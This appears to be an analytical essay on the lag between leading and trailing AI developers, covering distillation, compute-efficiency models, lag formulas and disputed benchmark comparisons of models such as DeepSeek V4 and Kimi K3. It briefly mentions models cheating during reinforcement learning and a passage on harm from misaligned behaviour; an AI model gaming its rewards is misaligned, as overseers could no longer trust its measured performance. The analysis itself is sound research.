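People who agree that distillation works still disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from it. The strongest claim comes from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the data collection, which is good evidence that the companies valued the data but doesn't show how much it improved their models. Their list of teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which came out after the original R1 and could only have contributed to later versions.

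Some companies have certainly collected enough data for it to matter. From the number of exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026, Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, with MiniMax getting most of them. By comparison, DeepSeek's student models needed about 4 billion, and one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets had 20 billion. DeepSeek's reported use of Claude was only about 150,000 exchanges, which Interconnects expected to have a negligible effect.

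Epoch AI takes a middle position and tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. On the made-up scale from the first section, where a tenfold difference in compute is worth 10 points, a threefold gain in efficiency would cut a 10-point gap to about 5 if the leader got no similar benefit from its own models. Epoch AI also notes that leaders can keep their best models private, that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that a follower still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

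Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, both see distilled data mainly as a starting point that gives the student a basic ability to reason, which reinforcement learning then develops. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so a leader's answers can't simply replace them. According to Millidge, the hard parts are building varied tasks, scoring answers reliably and preventing the model from cheating, and a follower has to solve these problems itself. Lambert adds that as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, distilled data accounts for a smaller share of a model's performance.

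R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained alongside R1, is their best evidence. DeepSeek gave the pretrained V3 model no examples of reasoning, only rewards for correct answers in the right format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, just short of R1's 79.8. V3 might have already learned some reasoning from AI-written text on the web, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model released before o1. That model reached 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for its standard version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reasoning without a teacher model. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read, it was much worse than R1 at following instructions, and it did best in subjects where a program can check the answers.

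Model size probably explains why these results differ from the 32B experiment, in which distillation easily beat reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it saw large gains only with bigger models. A follower building a small model therefore has good reason to train it on a stronger model's outputs. Reinforcement learning can account for much more of the improvement in the follower's largest models, which determine how far it is behind the leader.

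Millidge also argues that followers could replace the leaders' outputs. American developers pay experts in fields such as mathematics and medicine to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could hire experts at home to do the same. They use the leaders' models instead because models are much cheaper. A developer could also start by training the student on its own successful attempts. *SkillFactory* (2025) tested such a method on small models. After reinforcement learning, models that started from self-made examples scored 35.7 percent on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 35.9 percent for those that started from R1's traces. But R1's traces often helped more with the larger models tested, so the near-tie may not hold for the biggest models.

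Lambert and Millidge probably have the better case on mathematics and programming, where followers already have capable models and can check answers automatically. Distillation is likely to matter more when a follower enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead, and where a frontier model's answers would give a follower a starting point. Even Lambert and Millidge think distillation saves time and money. The claim that it is "the core" of a strategy is too vague to test.

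It may be impossible to divide the credit exactly between distillation and reinforcement learning. If a student needs a teacher's examples before it can solve any problems, and needs reinforcement learning to solve most of them, each step can look essential. The two methods are also merging, as on-policy distillation combines a student's own attempts with a teacher's corrections. A more useful question is how much later, or at what extra cost, a follower would have reached the same level without the leader's outputs.

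### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test would be to train two copies of one large base model, one with a leader's outputs and the other with only human-written and self-generated examples, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the second copy caught up after a little extra training, Millidge would be right. If it remained behind on a broad set of tests, or needed several times as much compute to catch up, the case for distillation would be much stronger. *SkillFactory* is a small version of this experiment. Followers have probably run larger ones, because they need to know which data is worth buying, but they have little reason to publish the results.

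Training records would answer some narrower questions. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have had any effect on K3. Records of when Moonshot collected the data and finished each training stage would show who is right.

Researchers can also look for traces of a teacher in the student's writing. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student gave to each sentence of the distilled student's reasoning. Sentences typical of the teacher were especially common early in the reasoning and tended to accompany correct answers. Other sentences reflected patterns the student already had and distillation had strengthened. The method has so far been applied only to models with up to 8 billion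 parameters, and it needs access to the suspected teacher's probabilities. Simpler comparisons of the words and phrases models use most work on closed models. They can show that one model learned from another's text, but not how much it gained.

A sudden loss of access to the leaders' models would be a natural experiment. If distillation is the main source of the followers' progress, their improvement should slow within a model generation or so. If Lambert and Millidge are right, the slowdown should be small and mostly limited to new fields. The result would still need careful interpretation, because followers could keep using saved answers, reasoning traces from the web and each other's open-weight models.

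## Whether cheaper training narrows the lead

Shared progress, copied methods and distillation reduce what a follower must spend to match the leader's older models, but they don't necessarily bring it closer to the leader's newest one. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that falling training costs spread existing capabilities but can leave the largest investors ahead. Researchers at MIT argued in 2025 that the gap would eventually close anyway, but a year later they concluded that whether it closes depends on how one measures capability.

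### Why the largest investors can stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* applies the access and performance effects from the first section to a curve of performance against spending in dollars, which reflects both cheaper chips and better methods. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz, Heim and Brown then make three simplifying assumptions: each developer's budget stays the same, everyone benefits from efficiency gains at the same time, and developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. A new capability appears once performance passes some threshold. In their example, a large investor crosses it after one round of efficiency gains, a company with a moderate budget after two, and an individual after three. Meanwhile, the large investor keeps improving.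 Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the company has one dangerous capability, the investor may have a more dangerous one.

Under these assumptions, the developer with the largest budget will reach each capability first. Its lead will stay meaningful only if better performance remains possible and worth having.

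Assuming constant budgets understates the lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the first and last periods, far more than shared progress added, though that relies on their doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. Assuming that developers use only their own models overstates the lead, because a follower can also download or steal the weights of another developer's model.

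The lead would shrink if performance reached a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so even a company with a huge budget has little left to gain on that task. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a content filter already catches most harmful phrases and a more capable language model would add little. Near a ceiling, efficiency gains still help followers reach the leader's level but no longer take the leader much further. Strongly diminishing returns have a similar effect.

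A leader can still dominate after losing most of its performance advantage. It can build its model into products that customers already use, or run far more copies than its rivals can. In securities trading and court cases, being slightly better than the opponent may be enough to win.

The argument is qualitative and doesn't assume a particular slope for the curve. It shows that cheaper training doesn't necessarily erode a lead, but it doesn't estimate how long the lead lasts.

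### A formula for the lag

With some numbers added, the same reasoning gives a rough length for the calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much training compute as the follower, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year for both. Distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by an extra factor *d*. If *C* is the follower's own effective compute at the start, the follower at time *t* is level with the leader's past self when

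*d* × *C* × *g*^*t* = *R* × *C* × *g*^(*t* − lag)

Solving for the lag gives

lag in years = ln(*R*/*d*) / ln(*g*)

The table also shows the capability gap on the made-up scale from the first section, where a tenfold difference in effective compute is worth 10 points.

| Compute ratio *R* | Yearly growth *g* | Distillation factor *d* | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 12 months | 10 points |
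| 10 | 30 | 1 | 8 months | 10 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 months | 5 points |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 4 months | 5 points |

Raising *g* from 10 to 30 cuts the lag by a third, although the follower still has the same share of the leader's compute and is 10 points behind. The lag is shorter because the leader now gains about 15 points a year instead of 10, so it was at the follower's level more recently. A shorter lag therefore doesn't by itself show that a follower has become more competitive. Distillation reduces both the lag and the gap because it helps the follower more than the leader.

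Here *g* includes growth in compute as well as better methods. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold a year, a tenfold compute disadvantage means a lag of about 11 months. If methods improve 10-fold a year, the lag is about 7 months. Epoch AI found the same average lag of 7 months for Chinese models, but the inputs here are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

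The formula stops working as *d* approaches *R*. With *R* and *g* both at 10, a distillation factor of 9 implies a lag of about two weeks, and a factor of 11 would put the follower ahead. But a follower can't learn from a model until it has access to the model's outputs, and it then has to collect the data and train. If that takes three months, the leader's effective compute grows 1.8-fold in that time at *g* = 10 and 2.3-fold at *g* = 30. For capabilities that a follower can get only from a teacher, the lag can't be shorter than these delays, however efficient distillation is. It will be longer if the leader uses its best model internally before releasing it.

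*d* also varies by field. Because leaders distill their own models too, *d* should count only the extra benefit the follower gets from distillation.

If the leader's effective compute grows faster than the follower's, the lag gets longer every year. The yearly increase, in years, is

1 − ln(*g* of follower) / ln(*g* of leader)

At 20-fold growth for the leader and 10-fold for the follower, the lag grows by nearly three months a year.

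AI systems that speed up AI research could produce such a difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, even with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, which is also the input researchers disagree about most. In the simulations, making AI more efficient eventually stops helping much if it still can't do the remaining tasks. A follower with cheap copies of last year's best model would therefore get a smaller research speed-up than a leader whose newer model can do more of the tasks.

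### Why a fixed budget might be enough

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that the leader's advantage will eventually become small even if its spending grows exponentially and the follower's doesn't grow at all. They call models trained on a small fixed budget "meek". Their argument relies on the power law for loss from the first section. The leader gets close to the minimum loss first, and the meek developer gets there later, helped by cheaper chips and better methods. The gap at any time is

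loss gap = *A* × (meek compute)^(−α) − *A* × (leader's compute)^(−α)

where both amounts are effective compute.

In their main example, both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, cheaper chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. Only the leader increases its spending, by a factor of about 3.6 a year. With their values for the constants (*A* = 1,070 and α = 0.155), the gap in loss rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader uses roughly 340,000 times as much compute as the meek developer.

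The timing of the peak depends heavily on α. With the smaller value from an older scaling study, 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The timing also depends on the size of the fixed budget, because the years are counted from when that budget was enough to train a leading model. For $1,000, that was about 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the predicted peak is in the early to mid-2020s.

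People who only want to run models could catch up sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large. Developers normally train a model that size on about ten times as much text, so training it takes roughly 100 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro scores of models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved quickly towards the best overall score. A comparison of models by size was inconclusive, but tentatively suggested a constant or growing gap.

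A small gap in loss can accompany a large gap in ability. In the data Pachocki published, a difference of about 0.15 separates GPT-4 from a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses come from different text, so the scales differ, but the comparison suggests that a gap of 0.09 could still matter. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic may improve its average loss only slightly.

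They were also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A model that only imitates human text has a natural limit, but one that learns from its own attempts can develop skills that rarely or never appear in that text. Developers now rely heavily on such training, so this uncertainty matters more than it did for models of a few years ago.

### Measures that converge and measures that don't

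In 2026 a group that included Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revised the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked which measures of capability make leaders and meek developers converge. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's score with effective compute *C*. Both developers start at *C*₀. The leader's effective compute grows *b*-fold a year and the meek developer's *a*-fold, where *b* > *a* > 1. After *t* years the gap is

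gap = *P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

A measure is *meek* if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every choice of *a*, *b* and *C*₀. Otherwise it is *mighty*. On a mighty measure, the gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant value.

Every measure with an upper bound is meek. A test score can't go above 100 percent, so if it keeps rising with compute, both developers end up near the same maximum. Unbounded measures can be meek too, but only if they grow extremely slowly. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the exact condition is that *P*(*C*) / log log *C* goes to zero as *C* increases.

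The logarithm of the leader's compute is *t* × log *b* + log *C*₀, and the meek developer's is *t* × log *a* + log *C*₀. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log *b* / log *a*, so taking the logarithm again gives a difference that approaches a constant. A measure that grows as fast as log log *C* therefore leaves a permanent gap, and the gap closes only for measures that grow more slowly.

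Hardly any unbounded measure in common use grows as slowly as log log *C*, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 as *C* goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A capability index that rises linearly with log *C* is clearly mighty. On the made-up scale, a leader whose effective compute grows three times as fast as a meek developer's would pull ahead by almost 5 points a year, even while both approached 100 percent on every test behind the index.

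The same models can converge or diverge depending on whether researchers measure the success rate on a fixed task or the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model fails at each one with probability *ε*. The longest task it completes with probability *q* is then about

number of steps = −ln(*q*) / *ε*

If the error rate falls tenfold, the task length grows tenfold. The table compares a leader with a follower whose error rate is ten times as high, before and after both rates fall tenfold.

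| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-step task, before | 82% | 98% | 16 points |
| Success on a 20-step task, after | 98% | 99.8% | 2 points |
| Length completed half the time, before | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Length completed half the time, after | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly, because a model may notice a mistake and correct it, but the formula shows how both trends can occur at once.

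METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has doubled every four to seven months at the frontier, according to Tadepalli. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models had both grown exponentially, and built a model in which the two growth rates are proportional. This is limited evidence, because two exponential trends at one company could have many causes.

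Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a projection that starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. In it, the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed, so its calendar lag grows by more than five months a year. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten. By then, the frontier model could complete tasks that take a person about 14,000 hours, compared with 67 hours for the follower's model. They describe the estimates as stylised, and the 14,000 hours is not a forecast, but the calculation shows that a follower can fall further behind in time while catching up on a test.

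Convergence can also take a very long time. On a bounded measure, the gap normally grows before it shrinks, so the leader may have a large advantage for years. Mathematically, convergence requires the meek developer to keep benefiting from better methods or cheaper chips. If leaders kept more of their methods secret, convergence would be delayed but would still happen as long as some shared progress continued.

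### Which measure fits a dangerous capability

Some kinds of misuse depend mostly on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues' examples are reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Once a model can do one of these things reliably, a better model may add little to the harm. The success rate on a fixed task is then the better measure. Because that rate cannot exceed 100%, trailing developers can eventually catch up on it as long as methods and chips keep improving, so a leader's advantage only delays the spread of the capability.

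Other dangers grow with capability or depend on who has the stronger model. An attacker with a better model may be able to hit more targets, exploit flaws faster or adapt when defenders respond. The gap matters for these dangers, and a leader that uses its better models for defence can reduce the danger from weaker ones. For example, it could find and fix flaws in widely used software before followers' models can find them.

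That advantage helps more in some fields than in others. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A large lead at the frontier is therefore less reassuring for biological weapons than for computer security, though defenders of computer systems still have to install the fixes.

Misaligned behaviour can change category depending on what researchers count. A model's rate of misbehaviour on a fixed test is bounded, because it can't fall below zero or rise above 100 percent. But a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves. If the rate is *ε* and the damage per incident grows *r*-fold a year, the expected harm is

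harm = *ε* × *r*^*t*

which can keep rising even while the rate falls. Two models with nearly the same test score could then pose very different risks.

Chess illustrates both kinds of measure. A program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is of little use to someone who only wants to beat humans. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win, so extra compute can still be valuable. Misuse of AI against an unprepared victim resembles a program playing a human, while conflict between well-equipped states is more like a match between programs.

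### Efficiency and spending on compute

So far the compute ratio *R* has been an input, but better efficiency may also change how much developers spend. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, many commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued that spending would probably rise. When a resource becomes more productive, people may find so many new uses for it that they spend more on it in total, which is known as a *rebound effect*.

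The outcome depends on how much more AI work customers buy when its price falls. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, their spending rises by half. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, their spending falls by a quarter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the *Jevons paradox*, the historical pattern in which more efficient use of a resource led to greater total consumption. Epoch AI thinks this comparison is weak, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use.

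It gives two reasons to expect a strong response in AI. Better methods make each large training run more productive, which encourages developers to do bigger ones. And if AI can do people's work, cheaper AI will attract spending that now goes to wages. Americans spend about 60 percent of GDP on labour and about 0.6 percent on computing hardware, so spending on compute has room to grow about 100-fold relative to the economy.

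Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era while methods improved rapidly, so efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. But they may not have caused the increase, since investors may have spent more mainly because larger models kept getting better. The increase also may not last. Spending on ordinary computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then declined as a share even though computers kept improving.

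Whether cheaper training narrows the lead also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek-V3's changes to network design to help at larger scales than any yet attempted, which gives leaders more reason to enlarge their training runs. An article in Just Security similarly argues that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important, because a company with a vast cluster can use them to go further. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it gives leaders much less reason to spend more.

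A rebound lengthens the lag only if leaders increase their spending faster than followers. If *R* rose from 10 to 20 with *g* at 10 and no distillation, the lag would grow from 12 months to almost 16. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between Chinese companies and the leaders had not changed much, but thought export controls and the construction of huge American data centres could widen it.

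Leaders can keep increasing their spending only while customers or investors pay for it, so Fogelson and colleagues regard AI revenue growth as an especially important measure. A customer who needs a fixed task done reliably has little reason to pay for a larger model once a cheap one succeeds nearly every time, but one who wants AI to take on ever longer projects may keep paying more. If most demand is for fixed tasks, revenue will eventually be too low to justify larger training runs, and the leader's compute advantage may shrink.

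## How far trailing developers are behind

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models is an average over 2023 to 2025. Other estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, sometimes for the same model. The estimates differ mostly because researchers compare different models, dates and tests.

### How Epoch AI gets seven months

To measure how far China lags the United States on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's ECI score and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI then averages the lag over every day with scores for both countries.

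The daily figures for the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The lag falls when a follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. If a follower released a model every three months and each was 64 days behind at release, its average lag would be about 110 days. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than averages like Epoch AI's.

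The follower's release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag to that date is only 52 days.

### When a score falls between two models

A trailing model's score rarely equals an earlier leading model's, so the estimated lag depends on which leading model is used for comparison. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), estimated an ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. This is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March. Kimi K3's lag is 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro.

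Another option is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure how far apart the lines are in time, which gave a gap of 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on when companies release models, but they are slow to reflect sudden improvements, so they could underrate a model that breaks the trend.

The estimated lag also depends on how researchers treat noise in the scores. Epoch AI studied open-weight models from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark data. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher.

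Over the same period, the average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's trend of 16.6 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly six months, so six months seems a better summary of the gap than four.

Epoch AI had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the seven-month lag for Chinese models over almost the same years, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference probably comes from Meta's Llama models, which are American and were among the best open-weight models for much of that time. The three-month estimate also used a looser rule for deciding when one model had matched another, which may explain some of the rest.

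### DeepSeek V4 on public and private tests

The choice of tests can matter more than the matching rule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's own tests, the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

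DeepSeek's own estimate was between the two. The company's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Some of CAISI's results, as percentages of tasks solved, show where the difference comes from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
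| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 scored close to the American models on the first three tests, which are public and widely used, but far behind them on the others. DeepSeek may have trained with the public tests in mind, and the best models already score near the maximum on them. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's.

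CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. But it chose to weight five fields equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning, two of V4's weakest, made up two-fifths of the result. Someone who mostly cares about science and mathematics could reasonably estimate a lag shorter than eight months.

Epoch AI also thinks its figures may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests.

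### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited votes on Arena, where K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and found that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

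scaling01 prefers the ECI because it takes account of how difficult each test is. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight was on agent tasks and short programming problems, which makes it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. But K3's ECI score was preliminary, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At the top of that range K3 would have been level with GPT-5.5, from late April, and at the bottom only with GPT-5.2, from December. The lag could therefore have been anything from about three to seven months.

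Moonshot reported results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, none covered cybersecurity or biology, and few involved advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of K3's hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the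 attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest models did so six and seven times.

K3 was near the frontier in web design and some kinds of programming but well behind in advanced mathematics and hacking, so the claim that America had lost its lead was too strong. K3 was still a large improvement on earlier open-weight models. Even in hacking, it did better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, which reached only step 11 in the simulated attack.

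### The newest figures and Claude Mythos Preview

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Fable 5.1 first reached in September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, had 323. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, so on this measure it is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

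The latest cybersecurity figures show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity tests, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag was four or five months. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. If this reduced the model's ability, AISI's result understates what Moonshot could have built.

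Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, was a large advance in hacking and has become a common reference point. The open-weight model K3.1 Pro has probably matched it. K3.1 Pro performed like the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and was level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. scaling01 estimates that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, has an ECI score of about 160, close to Mythos Preview's 161. But neither the AISI nor the Progress Index comparison was with Mythos Preview itself, and K3 is weak in mathematics, so K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos Preview in every field. If K3.1 Pro did match it, open-weight models reached that level about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch.

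### Looking forward instead of back

All the lags so far look back to when the leader had the follower's present ability. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. For a gap of *G* points on a capability index,

backward-looking lag = *G* / leader's yearly gain

forward-looking lag = *G* / follower's yearly gain

as long as each improves at a steady rate. With a gap of 8 ECI points and a leader gaining 16.6 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 5.8 months. If the follower gains 13.3 points a year, as Ivanov found for the best open-weight models, it needs 7.2 months to reach the same level. A follower that improves more slowly than the leader is therefore further from today's frontier than the usual figure suggests.

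In July scaling01 extended the trend lines to forecast when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview's estimated score. The national trend pointed to March 2027, 11 months after the model's launch. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai pointed to late December 2026, with Moonshot's 90 percent interval starting on 7 November. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's chief executive predicted a model of that class before the first quarter of 2027. If Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level when its weights came out on 4 November, it was slightly ahead of all these forecasts.

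### What unreleased models do to the figures

Leaders may have an ability well before they release a model with it. Correcting for this requires the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, for both developers:

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Counting from the end of training would lengthen the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 to about 21 months, minus any delay between the Chinese developer's own training and release.

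The measured lag can vary by months depending on the starting date. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it on 7 April, and Fable 5, the first widely available model of about the same ability, followed in June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview on 4 November, the lag was eight months from internal use, seven from the launch and five from Fable 5's release.

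How long a trailing developer waits between finishing a model's training and releasing it is usually unknown. scaling01 thinks American developers do more safety testing than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the true lag. Cloutier and colleagues accept that such delays exist but doubt that they explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster. They estimate that at most about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Fable 5's release, roughly half the delay for GPT-4. Judging by those two cases, lags measured from public releases understated the leader's advantage more in 2023 than they do now.

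Release dates are still the right ones to use for some purposes, such as predicting when criminals could get hold of a model's open weights. Completion dates are better for judging which company or country has the strongest systems, but outsiders seldom have them.

### Whether the gap moves in cycles

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap opens each time a leading company develops a new approach to building AI, and closes as others work out how it was done. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of benchmarks for each.

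| Era | First leading closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues say that the time halved with each era, which implies it was 17 months in the first. The initial gap also shrank from 35.8 points in the first era to 12.1 in the second, on a scale where the best model of each era scores 100.

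The idea of cycles is plausible, because copying helps followers most just after a major discovery. The halving is much less certain, because it rests on three cases, and the third depends on which model starts the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent. But GPT-5.2 scored higher on the chosen benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

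The calculation also measures the time needed to match the first model of an era, and a better model has usually come out by then. Kimi K2.6 came out four days after Claude Opus 4.7 and three days before GPT-5.5, both of which scored well above it on the ECI. Followers could match the first model of each era faster each time without getting closer to the current leader.

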